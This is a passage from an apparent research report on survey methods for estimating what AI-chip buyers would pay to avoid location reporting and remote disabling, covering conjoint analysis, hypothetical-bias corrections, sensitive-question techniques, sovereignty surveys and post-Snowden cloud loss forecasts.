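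Every task should include an option to buy neither chip. Without it, an officer who would reject both still has to pick one, and that pick is counted as a purchase. The estimation should also include the refusals. Zou offered the option but dropped it when estimating values, so the results describe trade-offs among people who would choose some plan. An officer who strongly objects to remote disabling may choose neither chip whenever both have it, so dropping those answers would lose evidence from the most averse buyers.

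Twelve choice tasks is a reasonable number for professionals who know the product. Goebel and colleagues' respondents completed 16 tasks with an interviewer on the telephone to help, and the whole survey took 45 to 60 minutes. Zou's respondents completed six tasks in a survey that took a median of 11 minutes.

For sample size, Goebel and colleagues used a rule of thumb: respondents times tasks times products per task, divided by the largest number of levels of any attribute, should be at least 500. Their study reached 708. With 200 officers, 12 tasks, two chips per task and four price levels, the result is 1,200. The rule helps ensure that each level appears often enough, but it doesn't make the sample representative. Comparing groups takes more people. Morgner and colleagues followed guidance that calls for at least 200 respondents per subgroup, which would mean 1,000 officers for the five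 kinds of buyer. Few studies could recruit that many, so the researcher should choose one or two comparisons in advance.

The last step before the main survey is a pilot. Morgner and colleagues had seven experts review their questionnaire and then tested it on 60 people. A chip pilot might use 15 to 20 officers from smaller organisations, which saves the scarce large buyers for the main survey. It should check how often officers choose neither chip and whether any of them ignore an attribute entirely, because an officer who ignores price will seem to have an unlimited willingness to pay.

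The main survey should also include one or two "holdout" tasks, which are the same for every respondent and are used to test the model's predictions, not to estimate the model. For home cameras, Morgner and colleagues' model predicted that 84.4 per cent of respondents would choose the leading product in one holdout task, but only 72.8 per cent did. The model correctly predicted which product would lead but overestimated its share, an error that would matter in a forecast of how many buyers will switch.

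### From choices to a price

The standard way to analyse the choices is the conditional logit model. It gives each chip a score, called its utility, by adding up the effects of its attributes:

V = b₀ + b_P × price + b_L × location reporting + b_D × remote disabling + other attributes

Price is in percentage points above the list price. Location reporting and remote disabling equal 1 if the chip has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Buying neither chip has a score of 0, and b₀ reflects the general appeal of buying one. Each officer also has unobserved reasons for preferring one option, which the model treats as random. If these random parts are independent and follow what statisticians call an extreme-value distribution, the probability of choosing option j is

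P(j) = exp(V_j) ÷ Σ exp(V_k)

where the sum covers every option in the task, including buying neither. A computer then finds the coefficients that make the officers' actual choices most probable.

An invented example shows how to read the results. Suppose that 200 officers make 12 choices each, 2,400 in all, and the estimates are b_P = −0.08, b_L = −0.32 and b_D = −1.20. Removing location reporting raises a chip's score by 0.32, and each percentage point on the price lowers it by 0.08. A price rise of 4 per cent therefore cancels the benefit exactly. In general, the price rise w that leaves an officer indifferent satisfies −b_L + b_P × w = 0, so

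WTP = b_L ÷ b_P = −0.32 ÷ −0.08 = 4 per cent

For remote disabling, the same division gives −1.20 ÷ −0.08 = 15 per cent. On a $40,000 chip, the two amounts are $1,600 and $6,000.

Both coefficients are estimates, so the confidence interval has to allow for error in each. A common approximation for the standard error (SE) of the ratio is

SE(WTP) ≈ √[SE(b_L)² + WTP² × SE(b_P)² − 2 × WTP × Cov(b_L, b_P)] ÷ |b_P|

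where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how the errors in the two coefficients move together. Suppose that the standard errors are 0.08 for location reporting, 0.10 for remote disabling and 0.008 for price, and that the covariances are zero. The 95 per cent confidence interval for location reporting is then 1.9 to 6.1 per cent, or about $760 to $2,440. For remote disabling it is 11.2 to 18.8 per cent, or about $4,470 to $7,530. The standard errors must allow for the fact that one officer's 12 answers resemble each other, otherwise the intervals will be too narrow. If the price coefficient is close to zero, the approximation fails, because dividing by a number near zero can give almost any answer.

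If ministries answer less consistently than cloud companies, all of the ministries' coefficients shrink towards zero by the same proportion, but their WTP stays the same because it is a ratio of coefficients. Researchers should therefore compare WTP between groups rather than raw coefficients.

The formula also assumes that each extra percentage point on the price matters equally. In Morgner and colleagues' camera results, a rise from €140 to €160 lowered the score three times as much as a rise from €100 to €120. The analyst should test this assumption by estimating a separate effect for each price level before using a single price coefficient.

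The model also predicts market shares. Suppose an officer must choose between a chip with location reporting at list price and an otherwise identical chip without it that costs 10 per cent more. The ungoverned chip scores 0.32 higher for the missing feature and 0.80 lower for the price, a net disadvantage of 0.48. Its predicted share is 1 ÷ (1 + e^0.48), or 38 per cent, even though the premium is well above the 4 per cent WTP. The conditional logit can't show whether 38 per cent of officers would always pay the premium or every officer would pay it 38 per cent of the time. This difference matters for predicting who will switch.

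### When buyers differ

Mixed logit models address this by letting coefficients differ between officers. They estimate the average coefficient and how widely officers vary around it. Repeated choices make that possible by distinguishing an officer who rejects remote disabling at every price from one who accepts it for a small discount. Hierarchical Bayes, which Goebel and colleagues and Morgner and colleagues both used, also estimates coefficients for each person by combining that person's answers with the pattern across the sample. If an officer's answers contain little information, the estimates for that officer end up close to the average.

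If the analyst lets the price coefficient in these models vary freely across officers, some officers may get a value near zero. Dividing by that value makes their WTP enormous, and a few such cases can dominate the mean. The analyst can avoid this by giving all officers the same price coefficient, by restricting the coefficient to values safely below zero, or by writing the model to estimate WTP directly.

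Goebel and colleagues' results show why the distribution matters. The managers would pay an average premium of 2.59 per cent for an audited supplier, but only 32.2 per cent of them would pay even 1 per cent. If both figures hold, that third must have had an average WTP of at least 5.9 per cent, higher than any price in the survey. The mean therefore depends on about 19 people and on extrapolating beyond the prices they saw. It is safer to report that most managers would pay less than 1 per cent than to report the average.

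Latent class models divide respondents into a small number of groups with similar preferences. In the invented example, an average WTP of 4 per cent for avoiding location reporting could come from 170 officers at 1 per cent and 30 officers at 21 per cent. A seller who charged 10 per cent extra for an ungoverned chip would attract mainly those 30. Because the model finds the groups from the choices alone, they may not match any category a regulator can recognise. Morgner and colleagues found two classes among respondents who judged home cameras. The classes differed clearly in what they valued but hardly at all in age, income, education or privacy concerns.

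### What carries over from consumers to firms

Much of the evidence on what people will pay to control their data comes from consumers. Zou asked respondents six times to choose one of two hypothetical AI-assistant plans or neither. The plans varied in price and in whether people reviewed the conversations, the company trained its models on them, and answers contained sponsored content. Users would pay $11.20 a month to avoid human review, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to avoid training. Zou gives no confidence intervals for these amounts.

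The dollar figures do not transfer to chips. A consumer pays for one subscription, while a procurement officer spends an employer's money on an order worth millions and has to justify it to colleagues. Two of the patterns could plausibly hold for firms. First, users would pay $9.45 to avoid human review for tasks they considered non-sensitive and $15.24 for highly sensitive ones, so a chip survey should specify the workload or vary it at random, for example between weather modelling and confidential drug research. Second, training on user data dominates public debate about AI privacy, yet users would pay least to avoid it. Chip buyers, likewise, may not pay most to avoid the features that attract the loudest objections.

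Evidence on foreign control is harder to compare. Prince and Wallsten (2025), in *Do people around the world care where their data are stored?*, ran choice surveys in seven countries and found only modest evidence that individuals place extra value on keeping their data in their own country. In EUCloudEdgeIoT's *Location Preferences*, a survey with 700 responses, companies mostly preferred local technology providers, and nearly half wanted to keep their data on their own premises. Firms may care more than consumers do, but the company survey didn't attach a price to these preferences, and most people will say they prefer a local supplier when it costs them nothing.

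Other studies of organisations suggest what to test but don't estimate what buyers would pay. Burkhardt used a form of choice-based conjoint analysis with representatives of information-industry companies and found that high security standards and access control were critical features of cloud platforms. *Stimulating data marketplace adoption in manufacturing* (Abbas, 2026) draws on earlier research suggesting that control over data may matter more to companies than efficiency or revenue. However, Anandasivam and colleagues found that users of cloud infrastructure would accept restrictions in return for discounts. If chip buyers are similar, a discount would overcome many of their objections, and a choice experiment can estimate how large it must be.

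### People and language models as stand-ins

Procurement officers are scarce and expensive to recruit, so some researchers study other people instead. CYBECO, a European research project on cyber insurance, asked participants to play the head of IT at a small firm and decide what protection to buy. In *Cyberinsurance adoption strategies and security of online behaviour*, an online experiment with 4,800 people in four countries, participants often bought more insurance and security than made economic sense. Real IT heads might do the same, but unlike the participants, they have to justify their spending afterwards.

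Language models are a cheaper substitute. In *Neither Consent nor Property*, Zhang and Zhu (2025) studied the sale of hospital data to Chinese AI companies, a market about as secretive as the grey market in chips. They prompted the Chinese language model DeepSeek to act as the head of data procurement at an AI company. In each of 24 tasks, it could choose one of two datasets or buy neither. They fitted a mixed logit to the answers and calculated WTP by dividing each attribute's coefficient by the price coefficient.

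Their prompt also specified how price-sensitive the company was. WTP is calculated by dividing by the price coefficient, so this wording affects the estimate. If describing the company as highly price-sensitive doubles the coefficient, every WTP estimate falls by half. More simulated choices would narrow the confidence interval but would not bring the estimate closer to what real buyers would pay.

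Zhang and Zhu tested a larger market simulation that used these estimates. In the simulation, 3.58 per cent of trades took place on formal data exchanges, close to an outside estimate of less than 4 per cent. Trade also clustered along China's coast, as it does in reality, but partly because they had placed the simulated buyers and sellers using real locations. Many different values of willingness to pay could produce the same market-level patterns, and the tests did not compare DeepSeek's choices with those of any human procurement head.

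The case for simulated respondents rests partly on a replication of 156 published experiments with three language models. The models reproduced 73 to 81 per cent of the main effects but only 46 to 63 per cent of the interactions, and the simulated effects tended to be too large. In a chip study, a general dislike of remote disabling would be a main effect, and a stronger dislike among ministries than among universities would be an interaction. The models were therefore worse at reproducing the kind of effect that matters most for predicting which buyers will switch. Newer models may do better, but they would need testing on this kind of task.

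A convincing test would compare simulated choices with those of real officers. For example, a researcher could survey 60 officers and keep the results unpublished, because published ones could be in the model's training data. A language model would then complete the same tasks, given only a description of each officer's organisation. Its willingness-to-pay estimates and share of refusals should match the human ones within sampling error for each kind of buyer. They should also be more accurate than a simple benchmark, such as the average from 20 other officers. The model's answers should also stay about the same when the researcher rewords the prompt or switches between American and Chinese models, which may reflect different attitudes to American control of chips.

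Until a model passes such a test, its simulated respondents are best used to check for confusing questions and errors in the analysis code before any real officer sees the survey.

### What the price says about motive

A standard choice experiment estimates how much buyers would pay to avoid a feature, but not why they dislike it. If the smuggling reseller and the health ministry from the earlier example made the same 12 choices, the model would estimate the same willingness to pay to avoid remote disabling for both, even if everyone answered honestly.

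Comparing features gives only a hint of why buyers object to them. In the invented example, officers would pay nearly four times as much to avoid remote disabling as to avoid location reporting. This might mean that foreign control worries them more than disclosure, but a smuggler may also fear remote disabling more, since a location report does little harm until someone acts on it. Comparing kinds of buyer is similarly inconclusive. If ministries would pay more than universities, the reason could be concern about sovereignty, larger budgets or more cautious lawyers.

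Latent classes don't reveal motives either. The 30 officers with a willingness to pay of 21 per cent could all be evaders, all work for ministries or be a mixture, so calling them "the evasion class" would be a guess. To separate the motives, the experiment would have to vary who receives the data, how precise the data are and who can disable the chip.

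## Correcting survey answers for overstatement, lobbying and concealment

The invented choice experiment put WTP at 4 per cent for avoiding location reporting and 15 per cent for avoiding remote disabling. Real officers might give similar answers and still behave differently when they buy. They spend nothing in the survey, so they may overstate what they would pay, which raises the estimate. They may also exaggerate or play down their aversion in the hope of influencing a rule or a price, so lobbying can bias the estimate in either direction. A smuggler among them is unlikely to give the real reason for objecting to a location check, so the main effect of concealment is that a wish to evade controls gets recorded as a concern about privacy.

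### How much people overstate

Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the money is real. To measure it, researchers ask some people what they would pay for a good, sell the same good to others (or to the same people later), and divide the stated amount by the amount paid. A ratio of 1.5 means people overstated by 50 per cent.

Several meta-analyses have pooled such comparisons. List and Gallet (2001) found that people overstated by a factor of about 3. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, found a mean factor of 2.60 but a median of 1.35. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, put the average overstatement at 21 per cent. Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2019), in *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*,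 assembled a larger set that included private goods and public ones, such as environmental programmes.

| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Stated value ÷ real value |
|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet | 29 studies, 58 comparisons | Mean about 3 |
| Murphy and colleagues | 28 studies, 83 comparisons | Mean 2.60, median 1.35 |
| Atozou and colleagues | 87 studies, 462 comparisons | Mean 2.11, median 1.41 |
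| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 77 studies, 115 comparisons | Average 1.21 |

Much of the disagreement comes from a few extreme results. Suppose five studies find ratios of 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.5 and 8. The mean is 2.6 and the median is 1.3. Schmidt and Bijmolt averaged the logarithms of the ratios, which would give a ratio of 1.8 here, and also dropped two results in which the stated and real values differed by a factor of eight or nine. In Murphy and colleagues' data the ratios ran from 0.76 to 25.08, so the mean is a poor guide to the ratio in a typical study.

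The selection of studies matters too. List and Gallet included eight results on willingness to accept. Two of them, both from one study, were at least 17 times the mean of the others, and that study had used different methods to get the stated and real values. Murphy and colleagues left out willingness to accept and required the same method for both values. Schmidt and Bijmolt's low figure covers only private goods, but the kind of good probably explains less than the extreme results do, because Atozou and colleagues found nearly the same median ratio for private goods (1.41) as for public ones (1.39).

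The most awkward disagreement for a chip study is over whether choice experiments overstate values more than direct questions do. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that indirect methods, mostly choice-based conjoint analysis, overstated real values by about 10 percentage points more than direct questions did. For "specialty goods", which buyers make a special effort to find, they predicted an overstatement of 28 per cent with direct questions and 40 per cent with indirect ones. Murphy and colleagues, however, found less bias in choice-based formats. Many marketing researchers also believe that choosing between products gives more accurate values than naming a price, because it resembles shopping.

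The two results conflict less than they appear to, partly because Murphy and colleagues' choice-based group included simple yes-or-no questions at a single price, which Schmidt and Bijmolt counted as direct. Also, of Schmidt and Bijmolt's 115 comparisons, 30 used an indirect method for the stated value, but only 9 used one for the real value. At least 21 of the 30 therefore compared a conjoint estimate with the result of an auction, a lottery or another direct method, so some of the extra 10 points may reflect the change of method rather than the absence of real money. Even so, a researcher can't assume that a choice experiment removes hypothetical bias.

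None of these figures fits corporate chip purchases exactly. The participants were consumers spending their own money on cheap goods, and the highest real value in Murphy and colleagues' data was $95.50. Extrapolating to the price of a chip gives absurd results. Schmidt and Bijmolt estimated that overstatement grows by about 0.02 per cent with each extra dollar of value, which would multiply every answer by nearly 3,000 when compounded over a $40,000 chip. Procurement officers also don't have to justify their survey answers as they do their purchases. Most of the studies measured the value of a whole product, while a chip study measures the value of one feature.

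Even in studies of consumers, researchers rarely check survey answers against real purchases. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, a review by Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, counted 39 tests that used partly binding choices in an experiment as the benchmark, and only seven that used choices people had made in ordinary life without researchers' influence.

The meta-analyses are most useful for giving a range of corrected estimates. Dividing the invented estimates by 1.21 and by 1.40 gives 2.9 to 3.3 per cent for location reporting and 10.7 to 12.4 per cent for remote disabling. A study should print these ranges next to the uncorrected figures, because the divisors come from studies of other goods and other buyers.

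The right correction also depends on the source of the overstatement. If officers care less about price when they aren't paying, the price coefficient is too close to zero and every WTP is too high by the same proportion. With real money the coefficient might be −0.10 instead of −0.08, which would lower the WTP to avoid location reporting from 4 to 3.2 per cent and the WTP to avoid remote disabling from 15 to 12 per cent. Remote disabling would still matter nearly four times as much as location reporting. But if officers overstate their principles, only the WTP figures for governance features will be inflated. On-site support offers a partial check, because firms already pay for it under contracts with known prices. If officers' choices imply that support is worth 12 per cent of the chip's price but the same firms turn it down at 8 per cent, their answers are at least 50 per cent too high.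 This check would miss any extra exaggeration that applies only to politically sensitive features.

### Binding choices and other corrections

The most direct remedy is to give the answers real consequences. In the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak lottery, a participant states the most they would pay, and the researcher then draws a price at random. The participant must buy at the drawn price if it is at or below the stated amount, and otherwise there is no sale. The best strategy is to answer truthfully, because a participant risks having to pay more than the good is worth to them if they overstate and missing a bargain if they understate. In a choice experiment, the researcher can pick one task at random after the survey and carry out whatever the participant chose in it.

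A study could give its questions real stakes by paying participants in computing time, since no firm will let a lottery decide whether it buys a thousand chips. A participant might choose between 1,000 hours on a chip that reports its location and 950 hours on an identical chip that doesn't. Choosing the 950 hours gives up 5 per cent of the payment to avoid the feature. At the mid-October rent of $2.74 an hour for an H100, 1,000 hours cost $2,740, so paying 60 firms would cost about $164,000. Other firms, chosen at random, would answer the same questions without receiving any hours. The ratio between the two sets of answers would measure hypothetical bias among the relevant buyers.

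This would measure the aversion of tenants, who lose much less than owners if someone disables the hardware. Evaders would also be unlikely to sign up in their own names for computing time from a known provider. The resulting ratio could still be a better guide for chips than one from consumer goods, but applying it to purchases assumes that officers overstate as much about buying as about renting.

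Even in binding choices, the amounts people state depend on the procedure. For everyday goods valued by direct questions, Schmidt and Bijmolt predict an overstatement of 9 per cent when researchers explain the binding method to participants and 33 per cent when they also run practice rounds. It isn't clear why practice makes this difference. A chip study should therefore choose one set of instructions in its pilot and keep to it.

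A certainty follow-up is much cheaper. After an officer chooses the more expensive ungoverned chip, the researcher asks how sure the officer is, from 0 to 10, that the organisation would really buy it, and counts unsure officers as unwilling to pay the premium. Suppose that 90 of 200 officers (45 per cent) accept a 10 per cent premium. If 54 of them rate their certainty at 8 or higher, a cut-off of 8 gives a corrected share of 27 per cent. A cut-off of 7 might give 33 per cent, and a cut-off of 9 might give 19 per cent. The researcher cannot determine the right cut-off from the survey, so should choose one before seeing the data and report the results for the others as well.

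Researchers also use "cheap talk", a short script warning respondents that people tend to overstate in surveys. Atozou and colleagues found a mean ratio of 1.42 (median 1.08) in comparisons that used some correction and 2.52 (median 1.58) in those that did not. This suggests that correction helps, but the corrected studies may have differed in other ways. Haghani and colleagues recommend that every choice experiment use at least one such method.

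Since direct questions did comparatively well in Schmidt and Bijmolt's analysis, the survey could also include one. Hofstetter, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *A De-biased Direct Question Approach to Measuring Consumers' Willingness to Pay*, correct open questions by combining them with yes-or-no questions. In their model, people overstate their true value when asked to name a price, and shift their answers towards a particular price when asked whether they would accept it.

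In a simplified example with invented numbers, officers who name their own premium give an average of 9 per cent. Other officers each see one premium, chosen at random from a range, and their acceptances imply an average of 6 per cent. If the premiums shown are centred on the true average, their upward and downward effects on the answers roughly cancel. The analyst can then take the difference of 3 percentage points as an estimate of the inflation in the open answers and subtract it. The correction works better for the average than for individuals, because an officer who had named 1 per cent would end up at −2.

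Hofstetter and colleagues checked their method against real purchases in two online studies and judged it accurate enough for pricing decisions. But they tested whole consumer products and said they did not address the value of individual features. A chip study would need its own estimate of how much respondents overstate what they would pay.

### Answers meant to influence a rule

A cloud company that expects its answers to reach the US Commerce Department may claim it would pay 30 per cent more to avoid location verification when the true figure is 3 per cent. If officials believe the claim, they may soften the rule, and the company will never have to pay the extra amount. The incentive reverses if the company thinks Nvidia will use the survey to price an exempt version of the chip, because a low answer might then bring a low surcharge. Schmidt and Bijmolt mention the same risk with consumers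 who suspect their answers will affect future prices. So the researcher can't predict the direction of the error without knowing what respondents think the survey is for.

Economists usually try to encourage the belief that answers affect outcomes, which they call consequentiality. A survey might ask whether to protect a forest at a cost of $50 in tax per household. If respondents think their answers will influence the decision, those who value the forest at less than $50 have a reason to say no, since a false yes could cost them money. Atozou and colleagues list Penn and Hu's 2018 meta-analysis of 132 studies, which found significantly less hypothetical bias where researchers had stressed consequentiality.

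In a chip survey, telling officers that their answers matter could reduce careless overstatement but increase deliberate exaggeration. In the forest survey, the same answer that supports the programme also supports the tax. But an officer who tells the Commerce Department that governance features are intolerable may help to defeat the rule without becoming liable for any premium. One solution is to ask whether the officer would support an exemption for the whole country if every buyer there had to pay an 8 per cent fee on each chip. An officer who would rather have the feature than pay the fee then has a reason to answer no. This works only if respondents believe that such a fee is a real possibility.

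To detect lobbying, the researcher can randomly vary the survey's stated sponsor or purpose. Suppose a university and an export-control agency both fund the study. In the invitations, the researcher tells half of the officers that the agency will use the results to review a rule, and the other half that the university is doing research on procurement. The rest of the survey stays the same. Both statements must be true, and every officer should learn about both funders before deciding whether to release their answers.

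Say that 100 officers in each group complete the survey, with an average WTP of 9 per cent in the agency group and 6 per cent in the university group. If individual values have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the standard error of the difference is

10 × √(1/100 + 1/100) = 1.4 percentage points

and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.2 to 5.8 points. The test would just detect an exaggeration equal to half the university group's average. It would probably miss a smaller one, and a researcher who has only 200 officers should know that in advance.

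A difference between the groups shows that the answers depend on the audience, but not which answer is true. The 6 per cent could still reflect some lobbying, because officers may assume that policymakers in Washington will see any survey on this subject. Asking them at the end how likely they think the results are to affect policy would help to reveal this. The researcher should also compare the number of refusals in each group, since an agency's name on the invitation may lead some people to decline.

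Averages can also obscure opposite reactions to the agency's name. Lawful officers may exaggerate their objections while evaders play theirs down to avoid attention. If the two effects cancel out, the groups shown and not shown the name will have the same mean, even though many officers who saw it changed their answers. Comparing full distributions, with resellers and universities analyzed separately, is more likely to reveal this.

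Researchers can also check survey answers against past behaviour. If a firm installed Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence while it was voluntary and now says it would pay 30 per cent more to avoid location reporting, the researcher should ask about the apparent inconsistency before discarding the answer. The firm may have a good reason, because software that an owner can remove is different from a compulsory check.

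### Buyers who will not admit the motive

Evaders have a reason to hide their motive, and privacy is a convenient one to give instead. If a survey asks why a buyer wants an ungoverned chip, some smugglers will choose "confidential workloads" and some will refuse to take part. Their choices between chips may still be accurate, in which case the total WTP is right and only the explanation is wrong. More cautious evaders may pretend not to mind the feature, which lowers the total. In either case the survey will understate how much of the aversion comes from evasion.

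Two techniques let people answer a sensitive question without revealing their individual answers. In a list experiment, the researcher randomly splits the officers into two groups. One group sees four ordinary statements, such as that the organisation bought chips from more than one manufacturer in the past two years, or postponed an order because of an electricity shortage. The other group sees the same four plus a sensitive one: "We have used, moved or resold chips in a way that export rules did not allow." Officers report only how many statements are true, not which ones.

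If the average count is 2.10 in the first group and 2.22 in the second, the sensitive statement accounts for the difference, and an estimated 12 per cent of organisations have broken the rules. The four ordinary statements need to include both common and rare ones, because an officer for whom all five statements were true would have to report a count of five, which would reveal that the organisation had broken the rules.

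The protection a list experiment offers greatly reduces precision, because the ordinary statements add variation unrelated to evasion. With 100 officers in each group and a standard deviation of 1 in the counts, the standard error is √(1/100 + 1/100) = 0.14. An estimate of 12 per cent would then have a 95 per cent confidence interval of −16 to 40 per cent, which is too wide to be useful. If all 200 officers answered a direct question honestly and 12 per cent said yes, the interval would be about 7 to 17 per cent. A list experiment would need more than 6,000 officers to match that precision, and there may not be that many organisations buying AI chips in quantity.

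Randomised response is more efficient. Each officer privately rolls a die before answering whether the organisation has broken export rules. On a 1 the officer must say yes, on a 6 the officer must say no, and on anything else the officer tells the truth. The researcher never sees the die, so a yes may mean nothing more than a 1. If π is the true share of rule-breakers, the expected share of yes answers is

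P(yes) = 1/6 + (4/6) × π

If 49 of 200 officers say yes (24.5 per cent), then π = (0.245 − 0.167) ÷ 0.667, or about 12 per cent. The standard error is √(0.245 × 0.755 ÷ 200) ÷ 0.667 = 4.6 percentage points, which gives a wide interval of about 3 to 21 per cent, though it excludes zero. Matching the precision of honest direct answers would take about four times as many officers.

The method depends on officers following the die, and a careful lawyer might advise them not to. In this example, the probability that a particular organisation has broken the rules is 12 per cent before it answers and about 41 per cent after it says yes. A yes is not proof, but it would interest an investigator. If a fifth of all officers ignored the die and said no to be safe, the expected estimate would drop from 12 per cent to under 5 per cent. The researcher can reduce this risk by collecting no names and explaining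 the method clearly, but can't remove it.

Evidence that list experiments and randomised response change answers comes mostly from surveys of individuals. *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions* (Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, 2016) compared survey estimates with the official result of a 2011 Mississippi referendum on abortion. Direct questions substantially underestimated the vote against the measure, and both techniques came much closer. The usual effect seems modest. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) pooled three decades of list experiments and found that their estimates typically differed from those of direct questions by less than 10 percentage points, and on some subjects hardly at all.

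A shift of that size could be decisive if the true share of evaders is 12 per cent. But a company that admits to smuggling risks prosecution, which is a stronger reason for silence than embarrassment about a vote. Companies therefore need more protection than respondents in most of these studies did, and they probably trust it less.

Both techniques estimate how many respondents have broken the rules, but not how much they would pay to keep doing so. The researcher could connect the two by comparing the estimated share of rule-breakers among officers who chose expensive ungoverned chips with the share among the rest. If the first group had 50 officers, its randomised-response interval would be about twice as wide as before. Procurement officers may also not know where the chips go after delivery. The most committed smugglers won't be in the sample, so the result is better read as a lower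 bound on evasion among buyers in general.

### What surveys of sovereign technology measured

Several organisations have published figures that look like ready-made estimates of the sovereignty motive. The best known is an average premium of 13 per cent, from *Tech sovereignty moves up the agenda* by GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile operators' trade association. In Britain, OVHcloud's *Half of organisations now see data sovereignty as crucial* (2025) reported that 65 per cent of organisations would pay 11 to 30 per cent more. In Germany, heise's *Data protection trumps price* (2025) covered a survey of cloud users that the polling firm Forsa conducted for the web host Strato. *Deutsche Cloud* (2026), by the German digital industry association Bitkom, reported much less enthusiasm.

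| Survey | Sponsor | Respondents | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSMA Intelligence | Mobile operators' association | Enterprises; number and wording not in the public summary | Extra payment for "sovereign tech" | 13% on average |
| OVHcloud | European cloud provider | 500 IT decision-makers in large UK organisations | Extra payment for a sovereign product that meets all their regulatory and sovereignty needs | 65% would pay 11–30% more; 6.5% nothing extra |
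| heise | Strato, a German web host | About 1,000 people aged 18 to 75, of whom 66% use cloud storage | Whether EU servers and data-protection compliance matter more than a low price | 65% of cloud users agree |
| Bitkom | German digital industry association | 603 German firms with at least 20 employees | Which drawbacks they would accept for a German cloud protected from foreign access | 12% would pay 10–20% more; 58% accept no drawback |

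The 13 per cent is the hardest of these to assess, because GSMA Intelligence gives the breakdown by sector, region and company size only to subscribers. Iacopina's *The rise of digital industries in the GCC and wider MENA region* describes a GSMA Intelligence survey of 5,320 enterprises in 32 countries, carried out between June and August 2025, which may be the source of the figure. A large sample would make the average precise, but it would not correct for overstatement. GSMA Intelligence also presents sovereign services as a source of new revenue for mobile operators, so its parent association has an interest in a high figure.

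OVHcloud sells the kind of product its survey described, and the wording favoured high answers. OVHcloud asked respondents to imagine a product that met all their needs, so they did not have to weigh sovereignty against slower service or missing functions. The band of 11 to 30 per cent is also too wide to give a useful average. The mean is about 7 per cent if everyone in the band would pay exactly 11 per cent and the remaining 28.5 per cent of respondents would pay 1 per cent. It is about 20 per cent or more if everyone in the band would pay 30 per cent.

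The Forsa survey gave no price, so it did not measure WTP. People who agreed that European servers matter more than a low price could have had an extra 50 cents a month in mind. STRATO, the survey's sponsor, nevertheless presents the answers under the heading of willingness to pay in *Deutschland bleibt Cloud-Skeptiker* (2026), with similar results for the Netherlands (66 per cent) and Sweden (61 per cent). The German figure had risen from 52 per cent in 2019, so attitudes may well have changed. But the respondents were private individuals storing photographs and documents, and only 39 per cent would choose European services exclusively if the prices were competitive.

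Bitkom's result shows how far a general preference can exceed willingness to pay. Among German firms that use cloud services or are considering them, 91 per cent would prefer a German provider. Only 12 per cent of firms would accept a price 10 to 20 per cent higher for a protected German cloud, while 25 per cent would accept a longer wait for new functions. The share willing to pay has grown from 7 per cent in Bitkom's *Wirtschaft ruft nach einer deutschen Cloud* (2025), but it is still less than a fifth of OVHcloud's 65 per cent. The two surveys differ in country and company size as well as wording, so wording can't explain the whole gap. It probably explains a good part of it, because Bitkom presented the higher price as a drawback and OVHcloud presented the product as a complete solution.

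None of the four figures can substitute for willingness to pay to avoid a governance feature. "Sovereign technology" can mean a domestic supplier, servers in the country, protection from foreign courts, or all three. A buyer of an ungoverned Nvidia chip gets none of these, since the chip still comes from an American company regulated by the US government. A ministry with governed chips in its own building already keeps its data in the country and objects only to the outside control that remains, such as the power to disable the chips. The surveys also don't cover evasion. A researcher could use them to choose price levels for a pilot, and the answers to Bitkom's survey suggest that many of these should be below 10 per cent.

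### The Snowden forecasts and what followed

Forecasters have tried before to estimate the sales that American companies would lose because of buyers' anger about US surveillance. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed its PRISM programme for collecting data from internet companies. Two months later Castro (2013), in *How Much Will PRISM Cost the U.S. Cloud Computing Industry?*, forecast that American cloud companies would lose $21.5 billion to $35 billion over three years. Castro worked for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank.

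The forecast was based on assumed market shares. Before the disclosures, Castro expected American companies to hold 75 per cent of a foreign cloud market worth $113.9 billion in 2016. Their share fell to 65 per cent in the low scenario, a loss of $11.4 billion that year, and to 55 per cent in the high scenario, a loss of $22.8 billion. Smaller losses in 2014 and 2015 made up the rest of the forecast total.

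Castro estimated the size of the fall partly from a survey that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, conducted among its members in June and July 2013. Ten per cent of the respondents outside the United States had cancelled a project with an American provider, and 56 per cent were less likely to use one. According to iTnews' *US cloud computing industry faces US$35 billion PRISM fallout*, there were 207 such respondents, so about 21 had cancelled a project. Castro acknowledged that the data were thin. They were also poorly suited to the purpose, because a firm that cancels one project may keep all its others, and "less likely" gives no amount. The respondents also answered within weeks of the news.

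In *The Cost of PRISM Will Be Larger Than ITIF Projects*, the research firm Forrester reached a higher total, $180 billion, by adding lost business from American customers abroad and from distrust of other governments. But it called that total "probably unrealistic", since most companies valued the services more than they feared surveillance.

Forrester later asked 1,668 technology decision-makers outside the United States whether they had halted or reduced spending on American internet-based services in the past year because of security concerns. Solutions Review reported that 26 per cent said yes. When asked why, only 34 per cent of that group, or about 9 per cent of the whole sample, cited fear of spying by intelligence agencies, so the follow-up question reduced the apparent effect by about two-thirds.

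In *PRISM's Business Impact*, Forrester used its findings to estimate a loss of $47 billion over three years for American cloud and outsourcing companies together. It put most of that loss in traditional outsourcing and just over $500 million in cloud services between 2014 and 2016. By that estimate, Castro's forecast for the cloud was roughly 40 to 70 times too high.

That comparison needs care, because Forrester also relied on what customers told it, and nobody can observe the sales that would have happened without Snowden. The wider total of $47 billion exceeds Castro's upper figure, and ITIF did not accept that it had been too pessimistic. Fortune (2015) reported that ITIF now expected losses across the technology sector to "likely far exceed" $35 billion, though it gave no new number. The forecast looks badly wrong for cloud services but much less so for a broader group of companies.

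Castro's low scenario assumed that American companies would lose 10 per cent of the foreign market, and Forrester found that about 9 per cent of foreign firms had cut spending because of spying. The share of buyers who reacted was thus close to the assumed loss of market share, and the large error came from treating a share of buyers as a share of spending. Many customers protected themselves in other ways, and Forrester reported that more of them took control of their own security and encryption than left American providers.

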